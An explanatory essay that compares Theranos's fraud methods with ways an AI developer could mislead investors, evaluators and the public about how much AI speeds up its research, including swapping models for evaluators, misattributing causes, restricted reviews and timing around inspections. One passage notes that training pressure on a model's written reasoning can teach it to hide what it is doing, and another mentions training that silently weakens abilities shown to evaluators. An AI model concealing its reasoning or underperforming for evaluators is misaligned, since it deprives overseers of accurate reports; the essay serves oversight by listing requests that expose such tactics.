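Securities law applied to Theranos even though it never sold shares on a stock exchange. The SEC's announcement of its civil case, *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), quotes enforcement co-director Steven Peikin as saying that being "non-public" or at an early stage does not exempt a company from the antifraud rules. Holmes settled without admitting the allegations. She agreed to pay $500,000, return 18.9 million shares, give up voting control and stay out of the leadership of public companies for ten years.

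The SEC's main antifraud rule prohibits statements made in connection with the purchase or sale of shares that are false about important facts or that mislead by leaving them out. A speaker violates the rule only if they intended to deceive or were reckless about the truth. An AI developer that tells a private investor its models have doubled the pace of its research is subject to this rule, just as Holmes was.

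A company that lists its shares makes many more statements that investors can sue over. It files a registration statement before the first sale, then annual and quarterly reports. Buyers can sue over a false statement in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The market price also makes their losses easier to calculate. In November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, so it had to consider its liability to investors as well as its safety policy.

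A statement like this one that rests partly on forecasts is harder to prove false than a claim about the present. Jina Choi, who directed the SEC's San Francisco office at the time of the Theranos settlement, said that innovators must tell investors the truth about "what their technology can do today", as well as what they hope it will do later.

### The Nate case

In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the privately held shopping company Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, summarizes the indictment. Nate's app let customers buy from any online store with one tap. Saniger allegedly told investors that AI completed the purchases "without human intervention", except in a few "edge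 cases".

According to the indictment, the AI completed effectively none of the purchases. Hundreds of contractors in a call center in the Philippines filled in the checkout pages by hand. In late 2021, before the holiday season, Saniger also had engineers write simple bots to handle some orders, though he had repeatedly told people that Nate did not use bots. He raised more than $40 million from investors.

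Customers could not have discovered this by using the app, because their orders would arrive whether software or a person had typed in the address. Nate's internal "automation rate dashboard" showed it, but Saniger allegedly restricted access and told people the data was a trade secret. That was a poor excuse, since a competitor who learned the percentage would still not know how to automate a checkout page.

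Prosecutors must still prove the charges. In a similar case about trading software, a California jury found in August 2026 that the founder of Block Bits, a cryptocurrency company, had deceived investors by claiming that its automated platform was already running. His co-founder testified against him under a plea agreement, according to Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*.

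### Why understatement is harder to reach

If a developer exaggerates what AI does for its research, investors might pay $100 a share for stock that would have sold for $70 had they known the truth. Each buyer has then overpaid by $30 a share and can sue to recover it. Prosecutors also have an obvious motive to cite, because the company received the buyers' money.

Suppose the developer gives a low figure, and shares that should sell for $100 sell for $70. Anyone who sold at that price lost $30 per share and might have a claim, but the buyers got a bargain. Only people who bought or sold shares can bring a private suit under the main antifraud rule, so someone who owns no shares has no claim under it, even if the company's delay in adding safeguards puts them in greater danger.

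A company can also lead outsiders to underestimate it by keeping quiet. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of the rule that covers misleading statements, though a half-truth can. A developer that publishes no estimate of its research speed-up is therefore much safer from investors' suits than one that publishes an inflated one. A listed company's filings must disclose major risks to its business, among other things, but no specific item requires it to state how much AI speeds up its research.

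A low figure can sometimes mislead investors in the company's favor. If crossing a safety threshold would force a developer to delay a product or buy expensive security, investors would want to know that the developer was close to it. Claiming to be well below the threshold would then make the business look better than it was. But investors would have to show that the claim mattered to the value of their shares, whereas the public might care about it for other reasons.

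By contrast, all three state AI laws exclude a fall in share value from their definition of property damage, and their bans on misleading statements apply to a company that plays down a catastrophic risk even if no investor loses money. The penalties are also very different. Saniger faces up to 20 years in prison on each count, while a developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risk in California owes the state at most $1 million per violation.

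## Which of Theranos's methods an AI developer could use

Few people could examine Theranos's device, but anyone can pay to use an AI developer's released models. Some of Holmes's methods would therefore fail within days if a developer used them to hide flaws in those models. A developer's internal research is much harder for outsiders to examine, and several of her methods would work for hiding failures there, some without the developer making any false statements.

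### What customers can already test

A Walgreens customer didn't know what the correct results of her blood test were, but someone who pays for an AI model can write a hundred problems, work out the answers and count how many the model gets right. A programmer soon learns whether the model's code runs. Many customers also give the same task to two companies' models, much like splitting a blood sample between two laboratories. Theranos advertised more than 200 tests, but its Edison device could perform only twelve. If an AI developer exaggerated its model's abilities that much, customers would notice in the first week.

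This is a good reason to doubt that a developer could repeat the Theranos fraud with a released model. Released models also limit how far a developer can understate its internal research capability. It can't credibly say that AI is useless in its own laboratory while selling a model that does similar research for other people.

They do not set a ceiling on what the developer can claim, because it can always say that its unreleased model is far better. If the models on sale a year later still can't do what the developer said its internal model was doing, the claim looks false. But the developer could answer that the internal model was too dangerous or too expensive to sell.

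Customers also learn late that a developer's pace of improvement has changed. Suppose, in an invented example, that a developer's rate of improvement doubles on January 1 and that it releases each model six months after its own staff start using it. Customers would see nothing unusual before July. They would then need several more releases to tell a lasting change from one unusually good model, which could take until the following year.

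Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for research speed Kwa used, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR, which had Anthropic's internal data, estimated about 2 times. If METR is right, Greenblatt's forecast was much too low, even though he is a specialist who had thought hard about the question.

Outsiders who tested the same model a developer uses internally would still not learn everything the developer can do with it. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies run their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than ordinary users. The figure is loose, but the point is sound, because a customer with one copy of a model can't tell what thousands of copies achieve when they share a laboratory's code and chips.

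Customers' tests are strong evidence about released models but weak evidence about unreleased ones. They reveal almost nothing about how much of the research was done by AI, because a finished model looks the same to its users whether a thousand people built it by hand or three hundred built it with AI agents.

### Secrecy about the research

A developer can hide its internal research capability just by not publishing. Its employees have already promised confidentiality, and few people expect a company to describe unfinished research.

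Secrecy is much more useful for understating than for overstating. To overstate, someone has to give an inflated figure, and investors can ask what supports it. A developer can understate by saying nothing, or by making a true statement that omits the upper end of the range. Mowshowitz recalls that about six weeks before METR's November report, Anthropic's system card for the model Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5 times. That statement is true whether the real figure is 1.5, 2 or 3. Anthropic may have been cautious, but a developer that wanted to mislead could use the same wording. The remedy is to ask for the highest figure the company considers plausible, which in August Anthropic had given only in the private version of its risk report.

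A developer hiding a failing technology would also need to keep former employees quiet, and OpenAI once had a strong way to do that. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some were worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI forecasting and policy there, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

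OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized. He said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over those shares. OpenAI released former employees from the promise.

OpenAI's severance agreements were harsher than Theranos's because they threatened property that people thought they already owned. The episode shows that a leading AI developer could impose such terms for years without the public noticing, but not that OpenAI was hiding a false claim about its models. The secrecy ended once a few people refused to go along with it. Even under California's new whistleblower rules, such an agreement could keep an employee from talking to journalists.

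A false public figure is harder to hide when more people know it is false. Suppose that each person who knows has a 2% chance (another invented figure) of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, with 50 such people and about 10% with five. Most researchers can see how much of their own work AI agents do, so a developer that said "hardly any" when the truth was "most of it" would need hundreds of people to stay silent. Only the few who had seen the calculation would have to stay silent if it said 1.5 when the truth was 2.

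Outsiders can look at what an AI developer buys. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Spending on this scale would be hard to reconcile with a claim that research had stalled. But outsiders can't tell from the total how the chips are used, because the same chips can serve customers, train a new model or run agents that do research.

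Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for the public to follow: how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research took about 12% of its research computing in the week of July 13 to 20 and that safety work took about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

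These figures can't be turned into dollars without knowing how much of the total bill was for research. They also cover only one week, which the company chose, and the company did the counting itself. METR might have been able to check the split between safety and other work, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment. Still, publishing the figures makes it harder for any developer to argue that they are too sensitive to release. The next request should be for the same figures for every week of the past year, with a definition of "AI-driven" written down beforehand.

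When a developer redacts part of a document, a reviewer who has read all of it can still tell the public whether the redactions seem justified. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its reasons were sound, whether it had weighed them fairly against the public interest, and whether any redaction mattered to METR's disagreements with the company. METR found the redactions small, and Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred.

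Secrecy is the easiest of Theranos's methods for an AI developer to copy and the hardest to condemn, because honest developers need it too. But that need is a much weaker excuse for refusing a reviewer who would keep the information confidential.

### Testing one model and releasing another

Theranos showed visitors one machine and ran their blood on another. The closest public parallel in AI involves Meta and Chatbot Arena, or LMArena, a site that ranks AI models. Users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns millions of these votes into a score for each model.

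In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. In its launch announcement, Meta promoted a score of 1417 on LMArena's ranking, but the score came from "an experimental chat version" that people could not download. Within days, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes both statements on his blog.

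LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could see what voters had seen. The Decoder (2025) reports that the customized version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The downloadable version ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found it in 32nd place.

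Meta's spokesperson described the entry as "a chat optimized version we experimented with", according to AiNews. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times when he left that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Meta's announcement did include the word "experimental", which gave attentive readers a warning that guests at Theranos demonstrations never got. The episode also concerned which answers people liked, which has little to do with a model's ability to do research. Outsiders discovered the swap quickly because Meta had released the other model, so they could compare the two. They could not have made that comparison with an unreleased model.

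A developer can also pick a flattering result without customizing anything. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about two million Chatbot Arena votes and found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and keep only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The paper acknowledges that several of its researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking.

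If all 27 versions were equally good and chance alone moved their scores, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high, even if no votes were forged. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score a company's entries receive, including those of versions it later abandons.

The method works at least as well for a developer that wants to look less capable. It could give evaluators an older model, or the right model with too little computing time or without the tools its own staff use. METR tried to guard against this in its 2025 review by asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that Anthropic had not trained the model in any way meant to silently weaken its research abilities, and that METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company. The questions were well chosen,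 but the answers came from Anthropic, and METR could not publish them.

An AI developer could give an evaluator the wrong model by changing one setting, and perhaps only the handful of engineers who manage outside access would notice. Swapping machines at Theranos was harder to hide from staff, because laboratory workers carried the samples and saw which machine they went into.

An AI model's equivalent of a blood analyzer's serial number is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's file. Changing any part of the file changes the hash. An evaluator can ask the company for the hash of the model under test and a log of the hashes its researchers used that week, neither of which reveals how the model works. The evaluator should also ask what settings staff use, because the same file can perform very differently with a minute of computing time than with a day. Better still, the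 evaluator can run the test through an ordinary employee's account.

A developer could substitute another model for a released one, but this would probably soon fail. Substitution for an unreleased model would work in both directions until an evaluator could check which model was running.

### Crediting the wrong cause

Many of the results Theranos produced on modified Siemens analyzers were correct, but the company lied about which machine had produced them. An AI developer can similarly report a real speed-up in its research but credit AI with the part that came from more chips or more people. Prosecutors say Nate did a crude version of this when it credited AI with purchases that contractors had entered by hand.

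An example with invented numbers shows how much room there is. A developer's progress is twice as fast as in an earlier period. Its computing power has been growing faster than before, which explains a factor of 1.3, and faster hiring explains a factor of 1.2. If the causes multiply, then

factor left for AI = 2 / (1.3 × 1.2) = 2 / 1.56 ≈ 1.28

AI alone would have made progress 28% faster. Someone who sees only part of the accounts gets a different answer.

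| Other causes the developer reports | Calculation | Factor left for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (1.3) and staff (1.2) | 2 / 1.56 | 1.28 |
| Computing power only | 2 / 1.3 | 1.54 |
| Staff only | 2 / 1.2 | 1.67 |
| Neither | 2 / 1 | 2.00 |
| Both, exaggerated to 1.5 and 1.3 | 2 / 1.95 | 1.03 |

Hiding the growth in computing power raises AI's apparent contribution from 28% to 67%. The doubling is real, and any outsider who measured it would confirm it. The last row shows that a developer can also exaggerate the other two causes, making AI's contribution appear close to zero and so avoiding any duty that depends on acceleration caused by AI.

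This calculation should count only growth in computing power beyond the old rate. If a company's computing power quadrupled every year both before and after the change, that growth helped set the old pace and can't explain the new one. You's figure for Anthropic is an average, a fourfold rise each year since 2023, so an outsider can't use it to work out how large the factor for computing power should be. That would take yearly figures for the computing power used in research alone.

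Honest people with the same numbers can also disagree about how much each cause contributed. METR credited AI with about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that research also uses computing power for experiments. If AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips. When Tadepalli counts those chips as a separate cause, AI's share falls below 50%.

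Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives rather than from its accounts, so his figure is more a challenge to METR's than a measurement. He also raises the question of how to count chips that a company bought because its AI agents could use them, which no accounts could settle. Such chips are partly an effect of AI, so someone estimating how fast research would go without AI might reasonably credit AI with them. But someone estimating the effect of a legal limit on research computing has to count them separately, and Tadepalli thinks his result favors such limits. A developer could pick whichever method gave the answer it wanted and defend it in good faith.

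Few people at an AI developer would have to keep a secret. A researcher knows how much AI helped with her own project, but not how the company's chips and hiring changed over two years. Only people in finance, planning and senior management know that. Theranos had to deliberately separate its teams to stop them from sharing information, but in a company with thousands of employees, teams become separated without anyone planning it.

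With rough estimates of hiring and computing power, outsiders could catch a developer that falsely claimed to have hired nobody, but they could hardly distinguish a factor of 1.1 from one of 1.3. To make that distinction, a reviewer needs quarterly figures for research staff and research computing that go back well before the acceleration began. The reviewer should decide how to divide credit for the acceleration among staff, computing and AI before seeing how much is left for AI, and should publish the results of more than one method.

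This is the most practical method for a developer that wants to exaggerate, and it works almost as well for one that wants to understate. The headline number passes every check, but it misleads because of how the developer chose to produce it, which few outsiders would think to question.

### Borrowed and restricted validation

An AI developer can pay a respected organization for a real test and say little about the terms. It does not need to copy another company's logo onto its own report, as Holmes did with Pfizer's.

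FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, written by professional mathematicians, that Epoch AI released in November 2024. No model at the time solved more than about 2% of them. In December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch disclosed only around that time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, explained that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch. OpenAI also had access to a large fraction of the problems and their solutions, apart from a set that Epoch was holding back.

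Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who contributed problems whom they were helping, which many of them had not known. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. When Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems in December.

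Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems or that the 25% was false. Epoch was a real outside organization, and the problems were as hard as it said. But the episode shows that a company can fund a test, see most of the answers and announce its score before the public learns either fact. A Theranos investor who had the Pfizer report lacked similar information about who had backed it, although the report itself was also misleading.

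A developer can also limit what an outside reviewer examines. In October 2025 METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether criminals could retrain its downloadable model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous purposes. OpenAI set guidelines for which recommendations were in scope, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR made 17 recommendations and disclosed these restrictions, but someone told only that METR had reviewed the tests would assume the review was much less restricted.

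The same month, METR published its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by AI. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. But it could interview only one employee to check the company's answers, and it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the difference in computing power between successive models. When it announced the review, METR acknowledged that it had assumed good faith for many claims and that its current practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

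METR's remark describes a weakness in its own method and is not evidence that Anthropic exploited it. METR's questions did uncover a mistake. Training pressure on a model's written reasoning can teach the model to hide what it is doing, and Anthropic first said it had applied a negligible amount. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A review should work this way when a company is honest but mistaken, but a company that had decided to lie would have had no reason to check again.

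More interviews would help, within limits. If one in ten of the relevant employees knew that an answer was false, a single random interview would have a 10% chance of reaching one of them, and fifteen would have a 79% chance. If only one in a hundred knew, fifteen interviews would have a 14% chance. Anthropic found candidates for the 2025 interviews partly through an open call for volunteers, and people with something awkward to say may not volunteer in front of their colleagues.

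METR's position has improved since then. It did not need the companies' approval to publish its report on four developers in early 2026, and in the autumn it interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. The remark about gaming therefore probably applies less strongly to the November assessment. But METR still depends on the company for the data, and it has not said that its practices would now withstand a determined attempt to deceive it.

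This kind of validation can support a high figure or a low one. Few people inside the developer need to stay silent, since a contract can also bind the evaluator to silence. Other evaluators can contradict a result on a released model, as Epoch's later test of o3 complicated OpenAI's announcement. For an unreleased model, the most revealing document to request is the contract between the developer and the evaluator, which should show who paid, who saw the questions in advance and who could stop publication. A reader can then ask for a second test on problems written after the model's training ended.

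### A board that hears too little

The directors of Theranos could not dismiss Holmes. OpenAI's directors did have that power, and they dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

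One of them, Helen Toner, gave more detail in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who had become the board's chair, rejected her account of why the board had dismissed Altman. He said a law firm's review had concluded that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or statements to investors had not driven the decision. The review found that trust had broken down, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

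Toner and Taylor both had a stake in how people saw the events, and the evidence the law firm collected has never been published in full. Neither account shows that Altman misled directors about what OpenAI's models could do. Toner describes a board that could miss the launch of ChatGPT, the company's most important product. Such a board might also not hear how much of the research AI was doing, because that is far less visible than a product launch.

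The dismissal also showed that a board's power depends on more than votes. Altman had no shares with a hundred votes each, but he had the loyalty of employees and of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which offered to hire him and anyone who followed. A board that expects the whole staff to resign may hesitate to act on bad news.

A developer could use its board as Holmes did by appointing respected directors and giving them summaries that executives had prepared. A few executives would have to keep the raw estimates to themselves. The directors could then sincerely tell investors that research was advancing quickly, or tell the public that the company was safely below its threshold. Outsiders might notice a resignation, or directors who learn of events from the news, but these signs usually come late.

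A director can say, without revealing any secrets, which model is the most capable one employees now use, when the board first heard of it, and the highest estimate of the research speed-up that anyone showed them. In August 2026 it would have been worth asking Anthropic's directors whether they had read the private version of the risk report or only the public one. If a director can't answer such questions, their presence on the board is no evidence for the company's figure, whether that figure is high or low. The method is easy to use, but it fools only people who accept a director's name in place of a measurement.

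### Gaps in inspection

Theranos kept the room with the Edisons out of sight while federal inspectors were in the building. An AI developer in the United States doesn't need to hide a room, because no inspector has a legal right to arrive unannounced and ask to see it. The developer can choose when evaluators come, which questions they study and when their work stops.

A developer could also exploit an assessment's fixed dates. METR's assessment of the four developers covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. A developer that knew the dates of such an exercise could wait until the day after it ended to give its researchers a stronger model. The evaluators' report would then be accurate for the period it covered but already out of date. There is no evidence that any of the four did this. METR designed the exercise around companies instead of product releases, which is an improvement because it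 could cover a model that never went on sale. But METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so readers could not easily see whether one of them was an outlier.

Gaps of this kind mostly help a developer that wants to understate its models' capabilities. A developer that wants to exaggerate them has good reason to invite visitors and control what they see, as Theranos did. In either case, the staff who arrange access would have to keep quiet about what they left out. The developer's own researchers might also become suspicious if a new model appeared soon after the evaluators left. People outside the company could become suspicious later if a newly released model turned out to have been in use internally for months.

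An evaluator can ask to choose the date of a visit, or to return once without notice. Chan and colleagues suggest another useful document, a list of the actions that AI systems may take with and without human approval. Engineers need an accurate version to do their work, so a false copy for visitors would be hard to maintain. If a developer said that AI only assists its researchers, but the list allowed agents to start large training experiments overnight without approval, the developer would have to explain the discrepancy. The list wouldn't show how much faster research had become, because agents can have permission to act without doing useful work.

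This gap exists now, and a developer can benefit from it without deceiving anyone. Outsiders can do less about it on their own than about the other five methods, because only a law or the developer's consent can give an evaluator the right to return.

### The methods compared

A developer that wanted to exaggerate would probably start with a real speed-up and give AI too much credit for it. One that wanted to understate could rely on secrecy and the lack of inspections, and might never have to say anything false. Combining the methods also makes each one harder to expose. For instance, if a developer redacts its computing figures, readers can't check how much of the speed-up came from AI, and a reviewer who has seen the figures may not be allowed to explain what is wrong with the developer's account.

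| Method | Direction | Who would have to stay silent | Outside evidence that could contradict it | Request that would expose it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy claims | Mainly understating | Many researchers for a large lie, a few analysts for a small one | Spending on computing; later releases | Full figures for a confidential reviewer, plus the highest plausible estimate | Easy, and often legitimate |
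| Swapping the model | Both | The few engineers who manage outside access | The released model, if there is one | Hash, settings and the log of models staff use | Fails soon for released models, workable for unreleased ones |
| Crediting the wrong cause | Both | Finance staff, planners and executives | Hiring and computing purchases, roughly | Quarterly research staff and computing, from before the acceleration | The most practical way to exaggerate |
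| Borrowed or restricted validation | Both | Those who negotiated the terms, and the evaluator | Independent tests of released models | The contract, and a new test on unseen problems | Available, but weaker once the terms are public |
| Reassuring board | Both | A few executives | Resignations, or directors caught by surprise | What the directors saw, and when | Easy, but persuades only people who don't ask |
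| Gaps in inspection | Mainly understating | Staff who arrange access | Employees' reports; later releases | An unannounced return visit, and the list of what AI agents may do | Open today, and hard to close without a law |
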